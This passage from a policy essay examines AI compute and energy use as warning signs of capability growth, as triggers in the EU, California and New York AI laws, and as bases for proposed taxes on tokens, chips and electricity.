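TasteVal is an attempt to measure progress per unit of compute. A busy H100 draws about the same power however useful the experiment is. At 1.5 kilowatts, an expert's 40 hours of H100 time use 60 kilowatt-hours, while Opus 5.5, with its multiplier of 2.3, would need 26 to reach the same score. A lab would probably use the saved compute to run more experiments, so its electricity use would stay the same. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, the same chips would support 16 times as much research after a year, and neither photographs of buildings nor electricity records would show the increase.

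Some of the gain would still show up in how a lab divides its compute, because AIs doing research use compute too. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Even a full 40 hours on the H100 would cost only $100 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, so most of the money went on running the AIs that designed, coded and checked the experiments. With a fixed number of chips, a lab would have to take that capacity from something else, such as serving customers. Its total compute would stay the same, which is a good argument for Anthropic's proposal that labs publish how they divide their compute.

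Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing forecasting models. In the AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group Kokotajlo now leads, the trend raised the probability that improvements in research judgment alone would cause runaway progress from 51 to 88 percent. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations, which assume that a trend on single-chip problems holds for years and applies equally to choosing which problems to work on. In the other model, an economic one by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, self-sustaining progress was likely if AI directed all experiments, but much less likely if a third of research spending still went to people.

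A compute count would regain some importance at the last stage of this process, when AI designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers this scenario, and The Decoder reports that compute alone would then limit the pace of development. The count still wouldn't show that a lab had reached that stage.

### False alarms and missed alarms

As an early sign of capability growth, compute or energy use can give a false alarm by jumping when capability doesn't, or it can fail to jump when capability does.

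| Measure | Likely cause of a false alarm | Likely cause of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | A boom unrelated to AI | Slow adoption, or systems kept off the market |
| World chip stock | Purchases to serve existing customers | Better software, or labs renting a larger share |
| Data center power and images | Half-empty sites, ordinary cloud work | More efficient chips, better research on the same site |
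| Largest training run | A disappointing large model, such as GPT-4.5 | Gains from later training or longer thinking, as with GPT-5 |
| Pretraining loss | Better prediction that adds little practical skill | The same gains from later training or longer thinking |
| Time horizon | Training on tasks that resemble the test | Progress outside software, or too few long tasks |
| TasteVal | Speed on small problems that doesn't carry over | A leap in choosing problems |
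| Share of research led by AI | Routine work moving to AI without faster results | A breakthrough that leaves the division of work unchanged |

Compute and power are most likely to miss capability gains when software is improving quickly, and to give false alarms when customer demand is driving construction. Both conditions held in 2026. Pretraining loss improves on a compute count in one way, because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as extra chips. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so much of what made GPT-5 better would not have shown up in it.

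Revenue moves faster than GDP, but it too can falsely suggest that growth is accelerating. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth sped up, which would happen even if neither company's own growth rate increased.

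An alarm that sounds when either of two measures jumps will miss fewer real jumps in capability than one measure alone, but it will give more false alarms. Suppose a compute count and a capability test each miss 30 percent of real jumps, and each gives a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet quarters. If their errors are unrelated, the combined alarm would miss only 9 percent of real jumps but give a false alarm in 19 percent of quiet quarters. It should miss fewer than 9 percent, because a capability test picks up the software gains that a compute count misses.

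The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm may lead to a few weeks of extra testing, while a missed warning could mean that nobody tests the model until it is already in use. This is a reason to watch several measures and accept some false alarms, as long as they aren't so frequent that people ignore them.

The measures least likely to miss a software gain are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone who can buy satellite images can count a data center's cooling fans, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the company's data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

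## Compute and energy as quantities for law and tax

A law needs a number that outsiders can check, and training compute is easier to check than most measures of capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it the most suitable metric available for identifying AI models that deserve scrutiny, because more compute tends to produce more capable models, developers can state the amount early, and other people can verify it.

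A developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before training begins. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 let developers estimate compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a training run achieves 35 percent of that, 10,000 chips will reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 33 days and cost roughly $16 million. The developer therefore knows before training whether the run will cross a legal threshold, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

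The supply chain also makes compute easier for regulators to check. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and a few cloud companies own much of the world's stock. An official who doubts a developer's compute figure can compare it with chip purchases or cloud bills. Data and algorithms have no comparable records, because anyone who has them can copy them.

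### The thresholds in law

The European Union, California and New York all use compute thresholds. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
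| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users.

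California requires anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on it before release and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

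New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this threshold with California's revenue test. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" in federal law.

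### Revenue and tested capability as triggers

Revenue is easier to verify than compute because accountants already audit it, and better algorithms don't make a revenue threshold obsolete. Such a threshold also spares universities and small firms. But a company earns revenue only after it has something to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars without releasing a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, California would require a report when the model was released but no safety framework. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws apply based on a company's spending on AI research instead, which would close this gap.

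Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, such as whether a model can help people make bioweapons. But they are hard to use as a law's first trigger because they require a finished model, there is no agreed set of tests, and the developer, who knows best how to get strong performance out of the model, would benefit from a low score.

The laws combine these approaches, using compute to select the models, revenue to select the companies with the heaviest duties in the two American states, and then tests to inform how developers address the risks. Heim and Koessler recommend this order. They describe compute as an initial filter that should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take.

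### Do compute thresholds work?

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail at reducing risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

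Fixed compute thresholds become outdated. The EU adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from mid-2024 with roughly 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-thirteenth as much. Meanwhile, developers keep training larger models, so many more pass the threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

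The two trends require opposite corrections to the threshold. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, would have to lower it as algorithms improve, while one who wants to watch only the most advanced models would have to raise it. Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of models. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but models with a dangerous ability would go unregulated once they could be trained with relatively little compute.

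Heim and Koessler propose updating the thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. But an update helps only if officials have decided which of the two aims they are pursuing.

A compute threshold can also miss a strong model. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU threshold, while its more expensive rival Llama 3.1 405B, at almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above it.

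Compute spent after training creates another gap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines four ways to gain capability with little new training compute: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding one, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference. The Commission's guidelines partly address the first three. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. No similar rule covers inference, although more inference compute can let a model do harder tasks. The best defense of this omission is that heavy inference costs money with each use, which limits how many people can use a model this way.

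Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but a tool for designing proteins may matter more for biological weapons than a much larger chatbot. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which neither California nor the EU adopted.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* accepts that compute thresholds are imperfect but defends them because they make potentially dangerous models easy to identify in advance. This is persuasive when crossing the threshold leads only to testing and reporting, since the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it just has some extra paperwork. It would be much less persuasive if crossing the threshold led to a ban. The argument also doesn't resolve the DeepSeek case, because a strong model that the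 threshold misses isn't flagged for testing.

### Official data on data center electricity

Governments know less about AI's energy use than about the compute behind large models. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counts most data centers as commercial customers, along with offices and shops, so its regular electricity figures have no separate line for data centers.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the main official estimate of data centers' electricity use, 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the US total. It estimated how many servers were installed and how much power each type drew, rather than using meter readings. This let it separate out servers with AI chips, which used more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours, but some of those chips also do other work, such as scientific simulation.

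The EIA has had trouble collecting such data directly. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the responses. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia.

Since 2024, the EU has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and reused heat each year. Only about a third of the expected sites reported in the first round, and the Commission publishes totals rather than figures for individual sites. The reports don't distinguish AI from other computing.

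The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and the form that accompanies the EU's code of practice covers the energy used in training. The training figure is specific to AI, but it leaves out the electricity that data centers later use to serve customers. The two sets of reports therefore can't be combined into a total for AI.

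Even perfect measurement of energy and compute would leave open what counts as AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts if its results later become training data.

### Proposals to tax electricity, chips and tokens

Definitions matter more for a tax, because each misclassified kilowatt-hour or token costs somebody money. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centers' electricity, chips, cloud computing and tokens, among other options. The usual argument for such taxes is that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, so the government would lose income if AI replaced workers. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, disputes that this has begun. It attributes the fall in labor's share of income to housing and self-employment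 rather than machines.

Virginia's lawmakers have gone furthest, approving what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. In Congress, Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, exactly 1 cent for each of the 176 billion kilowatt-hours in the Berkeley laboratory's estimate for 2023. The projection therefore seems to assume three-year-old electricity use, so the tax would probably raise more.

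Tokens are harder to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify a single token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, notes that Senator Mark Kelly's bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing by data size, as 10 kilobytes. A hard mathematical question that fits in 10 kilobytes may take a model hours to answer, while a 10-megabyte video that a computer merely copies would contain 1,000 units.

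Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge companies the larger of 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process and 3 percent of their AI sales, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes legislation. It sets no flat charge per token, and both rates would rise with unemployment. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that using two measures would stop companies from gaming the definition of a token. Calculating the tokens' market value still requires a price, however, and a company that uses its own model internally doesn't charge itself one.

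### A flat tax when prices fall 90 percent

Suppose an AI company charges $10 per million tokens before tax and uses 3 chip-hours to produce each million. Households spend $1,100 a year on its tokens, including tax, whatever the price. The government could tax tokens at $1 per million, tax compute at 33.3 cents per chip-hour, or charge a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT). In the first year, each option would add $1 to the price of a million tokens and raise $100.

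In the second year the price before tax falls 90 percent, to $1. The outcome depends on the reason for the fall.

| | Flat tax per token | Flat tax per chip-hour | 10% VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: price with tax | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| Year 1: revenue | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Year 2, if software needs a tenth of the chip time: price with tax | $2.00 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Year 2, same case: revenue | $550 | $100 | $100 |
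| Year 2, if chip time and all other costs become 90% cheaper: price with tax | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.10 |
| Year 2, same case: revenue | $550 | $550 | $100 |

The token tax rises from 10 percent of the pre-tax price to 100 percent without a vote in the legislature. Households get 550 million tokens instead of the 1 billion they would get under the VAT. The chip-hour tax also rises as a share of the price if chips become cheaper, but not if software becomes more efficient, because each token then needs fewer chip-hours. The VAT stays at 10 percent in both cases.

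Legislators could adjust a flat rate every year, but they often don't. Congress last changed the federal gasoline tax, 18.4 cents a gallon, in 1993. A rate that automatically followed the price of tokens would work as a percentage tax.

A flat token tax also raises costs by the largest percentage for the cheapest uses. At 2025 OpenRouter prices, a $1 tax would add almost 600 percent to the cost of a translator's prompt tokens and about 70 percent to the cost of a search-marketing firm's.

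*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax calculated as a percentage of the bill. It argues against a tax on FLOP with the example of a model that learns to write the same website code with half the computation. The FLOP tax would halve, though the code replaces as much human work as before. This objection is sound, and it also applies to a flat tax per token, which would halve if a better model finished the website in half the tokens. A percentage tax on the bill avoids both problems because it depends on the price.

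### Who would bear each tax

The company that sends the money to the government doesn't necessarily bear the tax. When chips are sold out, as SemiAnalysis found in early 2026, rental prices are already as high as buyers will pay, so a chip-hour tax would mostly reduce chip owners' income. Over several years, owners would build fewer data centers than they otherwise would, and customers would pay more.

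Most AI customers are firms, so it matters how a tax treats business purchases. In the five-firm economy, a 10 percent tax on the $60 of computing time adds $6 to the AI company's costs. If each firm passes it on, the law firm's clients pay $306 instead of $300. A competing law firm that used no AI would bear none of the tax. Under a 10 percent VAT, each firm subtracts the tax on its purchases from the tax on its sales, so both law firms' clients pay the same rate. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that taxes on AI's inputs pile up along the chain of production and reward firms for avoiding the taxed input instead of producing efficiently. Supporters who want to slow the replacement of workers may see that incentive as the purpose of the tax.

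Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare taxing compute now with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would tax AI services that consumers buy and exempt businesses. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption. It prevents tax from accumulating at each stage of production, but it also leaves most spending on AI untaxed. Even a 10 percent tax on every AI application sold in the world in 2025, to firms as well as households, would have raised only $1.9 billion, based on Bontadini and colleagues' figures. A general tax on consumption would raise much more and would still reach AI indirectly, through the prices of services that use it, such as legal work.

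### How firms would avoid each tax

Companies can easily change their token counts. A company could design a tokenizer that fits more text into each token, or charge for finished tasks and stop reporting tokens. Irwin and colleagues warn that providers could also count the same text differently for customers and for tax officials, or hide reasoning tokens. They suggest that cloud companies check the counts, and that a standard charge for each type of model apply when the check fails. This check is less reassuring when the cloud company is also the AI developer, as at Google. A business that runs a downloadable model on its own chips would have no token sales to report.

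A chip-hour tax encourages firms to buy faster chips and run them for fewer hours, use chips that the law doesn't classify as AI chips, or move the work abroad. A law firm in Ohio can use a model running in Canada without noticing. Faivre and Cen add that if the tax applies only to purchases of computing time, large firms can avoid it by building their own data centers. A tax on all use would prevent this, but it would have to be charged per unit of computing, because internal use has no price.

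An electricity tax is harder to avoid without moving, although the 1-megawatt threshold in Salinas's bill might encourage operators to split a site on paper to stay below it. Firms avoid VAT by hiding sales or selling from abroad, and tax authorities have decades of experience with both. VAT collects nothing from free chatbots, but a tax on tokens, chips or electricity would raise revenue from them.

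### Measuring the tax base first

Korinek and McKelvey argue that a tax on AI requires a measured base, and their own revenue figures depend on how that base is measured. By their estimate, a 10 percent tax on AI services in the United States would have raised about $16 billion in 2025. By Bontadini and colleagues' estimate, the same rate would have raised about $7 billion worldwide.

The argument is stronger for budgeting than for collecting a tax. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 without good statistics on incomes, and William Pitt's government received about £6 million of the roughly £10 million it expected. The tax worked because officials could assess individual taxpayers, and the returns then showed what people earned. Similarly, a tax on data center electricity would produce the meter readings that the EIA lacks. A government can start with a poor estimate of the total if it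 can measure each taxpayer's share, but it shouldn't promise the revenue in advance.

Relying on ordinary data is a particular problem for proposals to replace wage taxes. Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry that does so could badly underestimate the chance of a sudden fall in wage income. A count of chips could help as an indicator of that risk, even if the tax itself is a percentage of sales.

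### Universal basic compute and compute dividends

Some proposals would distribute the proceeds directly to the public. Altman proposed giving everyone a share of an AI model's capacity, which he called "universal basic compute". A compute dividend can also be a cash payment, funded by a tax on compute or by public ownership of AI companies. Korinek and McKelvey list compute dividends among the policies that governments might need if AI eroded wages.

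At present there isn't much to distribute. Epoch AI's count of 15 million H100-equivalents is about 16 chip-hours a year for each person on Earth, worth about $32 at $2 an hour. Korinek and McKelvey estimate US compute in 2025 at $219 billion, or about $640 per resident. A 10 percent tax on it would pay each resident $64, before accounting for any fall in use.

An entitlement to a fixed number of tokens would lose market value as prices fell. Someone who received 100 million tokens a year could sell them for $100 at $1 per million, but for only $10 after another 90 percent fall. The recipient could still use them to answer as many questions as before, but they would be a poor replacement for a wage. A fixed percentage of a company's chips would hold its value better, because the holder would earn rent on whatever those chips could do, but it would still need a steady supply of new chips to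 replace obsolete ones.

If people can sell their compute, as Altman suggested, most would probably do so through a company that bundled small shares for large customers. They would end up with cash, less the company's fee, so paying them cash directly would be simpler. Receiving compute makes more sense as a guarantee of access, for example if chip owners found it more profitable to use all their capacity themselves than to sell any to the public.
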